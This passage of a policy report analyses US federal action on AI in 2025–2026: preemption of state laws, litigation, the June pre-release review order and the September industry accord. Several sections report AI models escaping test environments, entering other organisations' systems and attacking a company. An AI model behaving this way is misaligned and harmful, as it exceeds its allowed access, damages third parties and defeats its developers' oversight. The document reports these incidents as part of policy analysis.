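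Thirty-six state attorneys general urged Congress to keep a moratorium out of the defence bill, according to Particle.news' *Bid to Block State AI Laws Escalates With NDAA Push*. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, criticised the idea, and Mike Rogers, the Republican who chaired the House committee, objected on procedural grounds (Particle.news, *White House Pauses AI Preemption Order as NDAA Push Falters*). Republicans in Congress persuaded Trump to hold back the order while they looked for a bill that could pass, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. They didn't find one. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reported that by 5 December lawmakers had left preemption out of the defence bill and the White House was considering the order again.

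In a post quoted by StateScoop, Trump then promised "a ONE RULE Executive Order", saying no company could be expected to get "50 Approvals every time they want to do something". The safety laws in California and New York don't require developers to get approval.

### What the White House cut from the draft

The Federal Register published the signed order as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) compared it with the draft and found the two "virtually identical" in substance. The White House mostly changed its stated reasons for the order.

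| Subject | Draft, 19 November | Signed order, 11 December |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Burdensome", and based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk | Not mentioned |
| Why states passed AI laws | "A fear-based regulatory capture strategy" | Not mentioned |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Criticised as ideological | Criticised as ideological |
| Child safety | Not mentioned | Exempt from the proposed federal law |
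| Review of grants to states | Agencies would decide alone | Agencies had to consult Sacks |
| Drafting a federal bill | Sacks and the White House's legislative affairs office | Sacks and Michael Kratsios |

The deleted sentences are the clearest written evidence that someone in the White House wanted to attack state safety laws because those laws were based on serious concern about catastrophic risk. Their wording closely resembles Sacks's October 2025 attack on Anthropic. Sacks may not have written them, but whoever did shared his view.

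The reasons for the deletion are less clear. Bullock pointed out that the July AI Action Plan had treated such risks as serious, so the draft would have contradicted the administration's policy. Officials may also have thought that a court would be more sympathetic to an order about trade between states. The cut didn't protect SB 53, though Bullock thought it reduced the chance that the administration would target the law from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". Shortly after the signing, Sacks was unsure about targeting California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025).

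The signed order required agencies to consult Sacks on which state laws to challenge, which to call "onerous", which grants to restrict and what new federal standards to adopt. Bullock doubted that Sacks would have time to review every agency's grants. Sacks left his post in late March 2026, about two weeks after most of the order's deadlines had passed.

### Sacks's argument about jurisdiction

Three days before the signing, Sacks defended the plan on X. He denied that it was an amnesty for AI companies or a moratorium, and said it was about which government had jurisdiction. He wrote that a company might develop a model in one state, train it in a second, run it in a third and deliver it over national networks, and that this "is clearly interstate commerce". He added that states would still be able to protect children and regulate local AI infrastructure. MRC Free Speech America (2025),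 a conservative group, quotes much of the post.

He also told Republicans who wanted their own states to stop AI from discriminating against conservatives that such laws would have little effect when Democratic states like California had "the most market power". Only a federal rule, he argued, could keep AI unbiased. He blamed state "ideological meddling" for Google's image generator having drawn George Washington as black, but Google's mistake came before Colorado passed its law against algorithmic discrimination.

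The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce. Sacks is right that selling an AI model across the country is interstate commerce, so Congress could have overridden the state laws, but it had just chosen not to.

Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, accused Sacks of "giving amnesty to Big Tech". Whether the plan was an amnesty depends on what would replace the state laws. If the order had worked completely, companies would have lost their state duties without gaining federal ones, as with the moratorium.

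The order targets state AI laws, and companies must still obey ordinary laws on fraud, negligence and consumer protection. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under such laws, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*. But such lawsuits normally come only after the harm has occurred.

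### The task force and the commerce clause

Trump gave the Attorney General thirty days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. She could argue that a law burdened interstate commerce, conflicted with existing federal regulations or was "otherwise unlawful". The Justice Department set up the task force on 9 January 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) wrote in June that no other agency had met its deadline.

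The first of those arguments relies on the dormant commerce clause. Courts have long read Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce as an implied limit on the states, which may not favour their own businesses over outsiders or burden trade too heavily. In September 2025, three months before Trump signed the order, Andreessen Horowitz published a version of the argument aimed at state AI laws.

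Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a judge can strike down an even-handed state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Andreessen Horowitz argued that laws like New York's RAISE Act would cost a lot and were unlikely to make people much safer.

Doubts about catastrophic risk could matter in court, because a law against an imaginary danger has no benefit to weigh against the burden it imposes. But a judge would first have to overrule the state legislature on whether the danger is real. The Supreme Court was reluctant to do so in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), and it generally confined the doctrine to laws that deliberately favour local businesses. The state safety laws treat a developer in Texas just like one in California. The Court in *Pike* had also noted that the law before it was not a safety law. Bullock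 concluded that the best-known AI laws would probably survive, although the task force might find a badly drafted law it could defeat.

### The Colorado case

Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block Colorado's 2024 AI act, which was due to take effect on 30 June. The company argued that an AI model is a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026). The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. It had never before intervened against a state AI law, Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported.

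The Justice Department (2026) relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's act required companies to guard against disparate impact, in which a practice unintentionally disadvantages one group. For example, a hiring program that favours unbroken careers might reject more women than men. The department argued that this requirement forced developers to take race and sex into account to even out the results. It also objected that the act exempted algorithms meant to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination".

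The department's stronger argument was against the exemption, which openly allowed some discrimination for a purpose the state approved of. The rest of its case is harder to prove. Bullock had noted that the act covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, so it added duties of care and record-keeping more than it changed what counted as discrimination.

Harmeet Dhillon, who runs the department's Civil Rights Division, said the state was making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". Brett Shumate, who runs the Civil Division, said such laws threatened success in the AI race. Neither official mentioned the task force in their statement, so it is unclear how much of the work the task force did.

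No court appears to have decided whether the Colorado act was constitutional. The AI Law Wiki (2026) mentions that the federal court paused enforcement, but it is a weak source, and a pause would not settle the question. Less than three weeks after the department intervened, Colorado replaced the act, which removed much of what the two sides were arguing about.

The department can claim some credit for that. In *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), writing for the law firm Jenner & Block, expected the intervention to encourage lawmakers to amend or delay the act. But the act already faced opposition within Colorado. Governor Jared Polis had long criticised it and even supported federal preemption to get rid of it. Phil Weiser, the state attorney general who would have had to defend it, was also sceptical. Legislators might well have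 weakened it that spring without federal pressure.

In August the department backed xAI again, against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the creation of fake nude pictures of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's opinion without making the government a party to the case. The White House had said it would leave alone state laws that protect consumers and children, and supporters of Minnesota's law could reasonably have thought that this covered the ban.

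xAI brought both cases. The department appears not to have started its own suit against a state AI law by December 2026, nor to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In November it created a second AI task force, which coordinates criminal and civil cases over the misuse of AI, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

### The Commerce Department's list and the broadband money

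The order gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to publish an evaluation of state AI laws and identify the "onerous" ones. The evaluation had to include any law that made models alter "truthful outputs" or made companies disclose information in a way that violated the First Amendment. The disclosure category could cover the publication requirements in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

The department missed the deadline. Lawyers at Jenner & Block (2026) wrote after the Colorado intervention that the department had still not published the evaluation, and it seems not to have done so by December either. Officials may have struggled to agree on which laws to name, since listing laws written by Republicans would have annoyed Republican governors in an election year. They may also have preferred to leave every state unsure whether its laws would be named.

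The delay held up the order's main financial threat. Trump had told the department to deny states on the list their "non-deployment" BEAD broadband funds, the money states had planned to spend on something other than building networks. Those funds came to more than $21 billion, about half the programme. Unlike Ted Cruz's last version of the moratorium, the order didn't let a state protect the funding it already had by refusing new funding.

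States would have had a decent case against losing the broadband money, because Congress set the formula for dividing it and didn't authorise officials to withhold it over unrelated policies. Trump responded by having the department explain how conflicting AI laws endangered broadband. Bullock found this hard to take seriously, since a law that makes OpenAI publish a safety plan doesn't stop anyone from laying cable in rural Virginia.

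In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island rejected a similar attempt by the Transportation Department to require states to help enforce immigration law as a condition of transport grants. The judge found that the condition went beyond the department's legal authority, was arbitrary, and violated the constitutional limits on federal spending.

But the BEAD statute makes the government's decisions unusually hard to challenge in court. It exempts the programme from the ordinary law against arbitrary agency decisions, and it lets courts overturn decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state might get around these obstacles by arguing that the statute gave officials no power to withhold the money, but it could still wait years to receive it.

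The order also covered grants beyond broadband. Every agency had to consider whether it could refuse discretionary grants (those where officials choose the recipients) to states whose AI laws conflicted with federal policy. This provision didn't depend on the Commerce Department's list. A state could keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasted. The federal government gives state and local governments about $1 trillion a year, more than a quarter of it in discretionary grants, so this was potentially a larger threat than the loss of broadband funding.

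As of June 2026, the White House had given no sign of withholding money from any state, the Associated Press reported (Levy, 2026, *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*).

### The two regulators

Trump told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules, probably SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Of the order's tasks, this one could matter most for safety laws. The FCC had ninety days, but they would begin only when the Commerce Department published its list, so there was no deadline until then.

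The FCC would also need authority from Congress. The Communications Act lets it regulate telecommunications services, and an AI model isn't one. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who strongly supports preemption, studied the question and called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility", as quoted by Bullock.

In July 2026, nearly four months late, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to propose a policy statement on what it called the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the FTC's reasoning. Users expect an AI system to try to give them accurate answers, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers the answers towards some other goal, such as correcting a historical injustice. Federal law forbids deceptive business practices, and it overrides any state law that forces a company to engage in them.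 Honest mistakes, including the false statements that AI models make up, don't count as deception.

The FTC (2026) used Colorado as its example and described such a law as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with federal law. Colorado had replaced its original act by then (Sequeira, 2026), but the commission said the new law raised similar concerns.

Under the FTC's own proposal, a company can avoid deceiving people by telling them clearly what its system is designed to do. A company in Colorado could therefore adjust its hiring software to comply with state law, tell its customers, and obey both governments, which undercuts the commission's argument. The commission could reply that the state law still interferes with federal policy because such adjustments are hard to explain fully, but that is a much weaker conflict. The commission had also apparently never before used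 its ban on deception to override a state's civil rights or consumer law.

EFF (2026), a digital rights group, also objected to the plan on free speech grounds, arguing that the FTC would become "an arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate". This is awkward for Sacks, who had called government control of information the real danger from AI. The FTC would probably answer that it was policing misleading sales claims, not opinions. EPIC (2026) argued that the FTC had no authority to preempt state laws. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) filed a joint comment with twenty other attorneys general, including Colorado's.

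The comment period closed on 31 July, and the commission appears not to have adopted a final statement by December. Even a final statement could not repeal a state law, so a company challenging one would have to persuade a judge that the commission was right.

### The exemptions

Trump also told Sacks and Kratsios to recommend a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws, and the White House released its framework in March 2026. They could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The order also allowed exemptions for "other topics" and did not mention catastrophic risk.

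These exemptions limit only what the White House could ask Congress to pass. The Justice Department can still sue over a child safety law, and an agency can still withhold a grant because of one. Some conservatives thought officials would leave such laws alone anyway. Bullock was less sure, because a state can present almost any AI law as a way to protect children, and some of the laws the White House most disliked could be rewritten as child safety laws.

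In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia introduced HB 286, a bill that would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans and would have protected employees who reported dangers. Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that he told the House about a teenager who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. On 12 February 2026, the White House sent a memo to the state Senate's Republican leader. The one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda".

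According to KUER (2026), Mike McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when asked. The memo contains no argument, although publishing a safety plan could conceivably reveal something useful to an enemy.

### Whether the order deterred states

The Utah bill had passed its committee unanimously, according to PYMNTS. After the memo, the House set it aside and never held a final vote. Supporters of the bill put up billboards attacking Sacks. Melissa McKay, who campaigned for it, told Axios that the memo had "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it", as quoted in *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). She had an interest in blaming Washington, but the timing supports her. Utah bills on chatbots and deepfakes kept moving, according to News From The States, so legislators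 had not simply lost interest in AI.

Federal pressure seems to have worked in two other states. In Florida, the Republican speaker of the House, Daniel Perez, refused to advance an AI bill backed by Governor Ron DeSantis and said Trump had made clear that Washington should be in charge. DeSantis had already dismissed the order, saying it "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", as quoted by Infrastructure Brief. In Virginia, the threat to broadband money helped persuade lawmakers to hold back, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

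The order's effect is harder to see nationally. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Babwah Brennen (2026) counted 109 new AI laws in 29 states by 1 July, compared with 121 laws in 39 states a year earlier, a drop of about a tenth in laws and a quarter in states. Part of the drop is due to the legislative calendar rather than Trump, because Texas, Nevada, Montana and North Dakota hold no regular sessions in even-numbered years. Ten of the states without a new AI law were also still in session.

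If the threat to broadband money had been decisive, states with more of it at stake should have passed fewer AI laws. The averages fit that pattern only because California had not yet passed one. States that had passed AI laws had an average of $742 million in BEAD funding, compared with $921 million for those that hadn't. Once California passed a law, as expected, the averages would become $874 million and $780 million respectively.

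There is better evidence that the order changed what states regulated. Fourteen states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products, up from two in 2025, and eight of the fourteen had Republican governors and legislatures. Many states also passed laws on data centres. Trump had named child safety and data centres as subjects for the states. But regulating them was popular anyway, so lawmakers may have chosen these subjects to win votes.

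State laws on catastrophic AI risk spread slowly. The order didn't stop New York from enacting the RAISE Act, and California kept enforcing SB 53 while its legislators worked on new bills about chatbots and AI in the workplace. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections. Illinois went further than California or New York by requiring independent audits. Its bill, sponsored by Mary Edly-Allen, passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes.

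Utah's bill was similar in substance to the New York law. The memo that stopped it didn't rely on any of the legal powers in Trump's order, but Utah's Republican leaders had reason to care what a Republican White House thought.

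## The June 2026 order on government access to models before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking AI developers to let the government examine some of their models before release. He had revoked Biden's reporting rules on his first day back in office, and less than six months before the order he had told agencies to fight state AI laws. The change began in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public.

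### What Mythos could do, and how officials responded

Anthropic said that Mythos could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. A zero-day flaw is one that the software's maker doesn't know about, so there is no fix when an attacker first uses it. Mythos could also combine several flaws into one attack, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

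Anthropic gave the model only to selected technology companies and financial institutions, so that they could fix their software first. But tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute soon found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives. Kahn reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from offering Mythos to more companies but did not scrutinise OpenAI's similar programme as closely. Officials were already deciding who could use one company's model, and they had no published rule for doing so.

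The government's dispute with Anthropic made this harder. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, but the White House was looking for a way to let agencies use its new models anyway. Also in April, Collin Burns left as head of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, after less than a week. 张 writes in *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数* that, according to the Washington Post, Burns had to leave because he had once worked for Anthropic.

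### The proposal for a licence and the cancelled signing

On 4 May The New York Times reported that the White House was considering government oversight of models before their release. *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026), an AFP story published by Citizen Digital, called this "a sharp reversal". Two days later Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that developers might have to wait to release new models until they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

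Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, replied on X the same day that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" (Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026)). She and Bessent wanted companies to give the government a first look at new models voluntarily, according to TechCentral.ie. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his under secretary Emil Michael wanted tighter restrictions, mainly to keep the technology from China. Michael is a former Uber executive, so not every appointee from Silicon Valley favored less regulation.

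The draft order took Wiles and Bessent's approach. It would have let companies submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to ninety days before release. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, but cancelled the signing while some of them were on their way. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

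David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had phoned Trump that day. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Sacks had attended official briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. According to a Politico story that Kahn cites, Sacks then told Trump that voluntary testing would work like a licence in practice and slow releases. He also feared that a later administration could easily make testing compulsory.

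Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that build frontier models, so they had a commercial reason to object, whatever they thought of the danger. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which faced the same possible delay, supported the plan.

### What the order asks of companies

Twelve days later, Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It covers models whose "advanced cyber capabilities" exceed a threshold that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets using classified tests. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

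The order gave officials sixty days to design a framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to thirty days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. Breaking Defense (2026) described the thirty days as coming before publication, but the order places them before the release to partners, so the public may wait more than thirty days.

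The order specifies little about what the government may do with the results. Officials can share their assessments with developers, and must protect confidential information and intellectual property. A separate part creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The order gives officials no power to block a model, and it expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence.

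*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found two notable changes from the May draft. The order cut the government's access from ninety days to thirty, although some in the industry had wanted fourteen, and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials to be consulted.

| Subject | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
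|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations, or fewer for biological models | Those whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold |
| What developers provide | Reports on training and security, and the results of their own safety tests | Access to the model itself |
| When | Regularly, including before planned training | Up to thirty days before release to trusted partners |
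| Who receives it | The Commerce Department | "The Federal Government", under rules designed by the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA |
| Dangers covered | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of human control | Hacking |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

Trump's order goes further than Biden's in letting government testers examine a model directly, whereas Biden's relied on what companies reported about their own tests. Trump's threshold is also based on what a model can do, which is a more direct measure of the danger than the amount of computing used to train it, the basis of Biden's threshold. But developers can calculate their computing in advance, and they can't look up Trump's threshold because it is classified. Participation is also voluntary, and a developer that declines has no obligations under the order.

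### Sacks's "FDA for AI" and the case for review

Sacks responded publicly in a Fox Business interview the following Monday. He said the United States could lose its race with China if it set up "an FDA for AI", and that he would prefer "one rulebook" agreed with Congress.

The warning fits Hassett's proposal much better than the order Trump had signed. Hassett's proposal would require developers to prove their models safe, which is harder for a general-purpose AI model than for a drug. A drug trial tests one treatment for a particular illness, but people use the same model for thousands of purposes. The skill that makes Mythos useful to hackers is also the one banks need to find weaknesses in their own systems. A regulator that rejected every model with that skill would also deprive defenders of it.

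A short review before release reduces this problem by letting defenders use the model first. The security agencies also know things about foreign hackers that companies don't. Kahn notes that staff at CAISI, which already tested models, did not necessarily have access to classified information or the most advanced hacking expertise.

Thirty days may be too short, however, because testers might find hundreds of flaws that take months to repair, and the order gives them no way to extend the wait. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a flaw secret and use it. The order leaves it to the framework to set the terms on which agencies may use submitted models.

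Sacks reasonably argued that voluntary rules could become compulsory in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) thought the review periods and the special status of trusted partners could "harden into de facto compliance expectations". A company that skipped the review would have trouble justifying its decision if criminals later used its model to attack a power station. His fear of a later administration is a weaker reason to reject the order. A president could propose compulsory testing even without a voluntary system, although existing staff and tests would make it easier to introduce.

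### Export controls, and a framework nobody could read

Within two weeks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take down both Mythos and its newer model, Fable. The result was close to the licensing Sacks had feared. Axios wrote that it effectively created "a licensing regime" that could eventually reach other developers. According to 张, the restriction lasted until the end of June, when Lutnick was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans.

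Lutnick used existing export powers, so he could have acted even if Sacks had persuaded Trump to abandon the June order. A published review process might have served accelerationists better, because developers would have known what the government wanted before it intervened.

OpenAI said in the week of the signing that it would take part (Dent (2026), in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). But officials were still negotiating voluntary standards with developers in early July (Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). At the end of that month, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was unclear how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether companies could really refuse.

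The sixty days ended on 1 August. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) appeared two days later. That month an official said the text was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House did not publish the text, which was still secret on 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), shortly before the administration reached a separate accord with AI companies.

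Groups from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the companies that had read it were mostly large, and officials had left most open-source developers out of the preview. Sacks and Andreessen had long warned that AI regulation would favour big companies over small ones. Secret rules do that more surely than a published law like California's, which start-ups can read.

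The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system and listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The secrecy also makes it hard to judge how companies have used the framework. OpenAI's promise shows that it is willing to submit models, but not whether a review has ever delayed a release or led a company to change a model.

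The order may have changed little in practice. CSIS points out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements with CAISI to test their models for national security risks before public release. On that view, the order mainly brought more agencies into an existing practice.

### Susie Wiles takes charge

After Sacks left and Sriram Krishnan followed in June, nobody from venture capital ran AI policy day to day at the White House. A larger group of officials took over the work, and Wiles, a political strategist with no background in technology, began coordinating them.

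Accounts of Wiles's role differ. Axios wrote in June that she had not typically been involved in day-to-day AI policy, though she had listened to Bessent's worries about Mythos and helped reopen talks with Anthropic. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, written after she lost the job, calls her the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months, a period that would begin around the time Sacks left. Both could be right if she settled disputes between departments and left the details to others, or if her role grew over the summer.

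Bessent's allies thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had been too slow to respond to the new models, while Cairncross thought the Treasury was interfering too much. The June order also gave Wiles, the chief of staff, a formal role. CSIS saw this as a sign that political judgement had taken priority over technical expertise in deciding which models to cover. The order's text eases that concern a little, because it requires officials to consult the chief of staff, through the national cyber director, about the testing process and the framework, but leaves the decision on the threshold to the NSA's director.

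In October Trump gave the AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (DiMolfetta (2026), *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). On 6 November he moved Wiles to a different role (Phillips (2026), *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*) and made Stephen Miller chief of staff. Miller spent his first week consolidating control and planning changes to staff and procedures, according to a CNN story relayed by Political Wire's *Inside Stephen Miller's First Week as Trump's Chief of Staff* (2026).

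Cairncross has left too, and the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, is acting in his place, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Gets New Deputy National Cyber Director*. The order's consultation rules therefore now apply to two people who took their posts after Trump signed it. The Information described the result as a "void" in AI and cyber policy that the White House was trying to fill. A voluntary framework is especially vulnerable to such changes because developers' willingness to take part depends partly on their dealings with particular officials.

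### Why the administration changed course

The announcement of Mythos best explains the order's timing. Bessent's meeting with financial executives, the limits on who could use the model and the plan for an order all followed within weeks. The order also deals only with hacking, the risk that had frightened officials. But a plan for the Pentagon to test models used by federal, state and local governments had been in the works before Mythos, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The July 2025 Action Plan had also called for testing frontier models.

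Other countries' rules seem to have influenced the order's design more than the decision to issue it. The White House modelled its early plan on Britain's approach, according to Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026). None of the officials quoted on the order cited a foreign law as a reason to act, and the foreign country Trump mentioned was China, which he gave as a reason to hold back.

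Sacks's departure probably made the order easier to propose. He had helped run AI policy from inside the White House in 2025, but in May 2026 he had to intervene by telephone, after officials had spent weeks agreeing on a text. Even so, his call made Trump abandon a ceremony when guests were already travelling to it, and CSIS concluded that accelerationists "still rule the roost".

That conclusion overstates the influence Sacks had after he left, when he could still delay and soften the policy but could not stop it. The most visible result of the lobbying was to shorten the government's access by sixty days. His main objections were that a voluntary review would turn into a licence and that a later president could make it compulsory. Both apply just as well to a thirty-day review, but Trump still signed the order for one.

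Voters may also have influenced the order, with the midterms five months away. In May, more than sixty of Trump's supporters, including Steve Bannon, had signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters published by the Future of Life Institute, 79% supported government safety tests before release and 87% supported letting the government block models that threaten national security. The exact figures deserve some caution because the institute campaigns on existential risk. If public opinion had been the main cause, Trump would have had reason to sign a stronger order and to publish the framework that followed.

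### Hacking or existential risk

The order contains no sign that officials had come to believe in existential risk. It refers to "new national security considerations" and sets a threshold only for hacking. A model that could help someone design a deadly virus, or that resisted its developer's attempts to shut it down, would fall outside the order if its hacking ability was mediocre. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House denied in a social media post that it was overseeing AI models.

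The order also treats AI as a tool that people use. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. This view of the danger was already incomplete, and it looked more so in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted research system and attacked another company without a criminal directing them.

An accelerationist can support everything in the order and still dismiss fears of an AI catastrophe. Andreessen and Sacks had both dismissed those fears while accepting that AI could help attackers.

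The review could still reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because a model highly skilled at hacking could more easily escape its developer's computers. Testers who had the model for thirty days could check whether it tried to break out of a test without being told to. The order does not call for this check or specify what should happen if the model did try.

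## The September 2026 accord with AI companies and the new AI czar

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a short list of safety promises at the White House. Five days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, which made Clayton the new AI czar. Trump took both steps after several of the companies admitted over the summer that their models had gained access to real computer systems during tests.

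### What raised the alarm

Developers test a model's hacking skills by giving it practice targets in an environment that should be cut off from real systems. That separation failed repeatedly in 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had also gone beyond their test environments.

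Less than a year earlier, Sacks had described fears of an AI catastrophe as close to science fiction, arguing that a chatbot could not set its own objective. The incidents don't strictly contradict him, because people had given the models their tasks. But the models pursued those tasks in ways their developers did not want, which is what safety researchers had warned about.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also describes local opposition to data centres as a problem for Republicans before the November elections.

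A researcher's resignation from Anthropic added to the alarm, and in September some industry leaders called for restraint. Dario Amodei argued that developers must slow down, and Sam Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would put off going public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

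Anthropic, which was preparing its own share sale, warned investors in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies selling shares tend to list every risk they can think of, because investors can sue over any they leave out. Even so, the warning is hard to explain as a lobbying tactic, since Anthropic wrote it for people it wanted to invest.

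### Trump and Sacks reject a slowdown

Trump rejected the calls to slow down. On the morning of the accord, he promised not to "stifle" AI, which he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution.

Sacks had already answered the executives in a CBS News interview on 14 September. "This is becoming a panic," he said. He told the companies to stop pretending that they needed "anyone else's permission", meaning that a developer worried about its own model was free to hold it back and should take responsibility for its decisions. Some reports claimed that he backed a slowdown, but he did not say that slower progress would be good.

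He was right that the companies didn't need permission. Anthropic and OpenAI had already acted without waiting for a law or for their competitors. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public in April, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its models attacked another company in July.

But a company that slows down alone may achieve little. Suppose five equally advanced developers would each spend three more months on safety if the others did the same. If one waits alone, it loses customers to the other four, whose models are as risky as before. Each company can therefore want a general slowdown and still keep racing. This was why Amodei had asked for an antitrust exemption. Sacks's answer applies to a company that could fix its own product by taking more time, but not to a risk that comes from all of them racing at once.

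### What the companies promised

The signed document is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading, because researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. Here it just means AI, as *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out. Trump prefers the term, and on the day of the signing he told federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

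Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for his company the same day Altman presented new products in a keynote speech. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. It sets out four "layers of controls and audits". The companies did not agree on dates for these until December.

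| Layer | Promise in September | What the accord leaves open | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|---|
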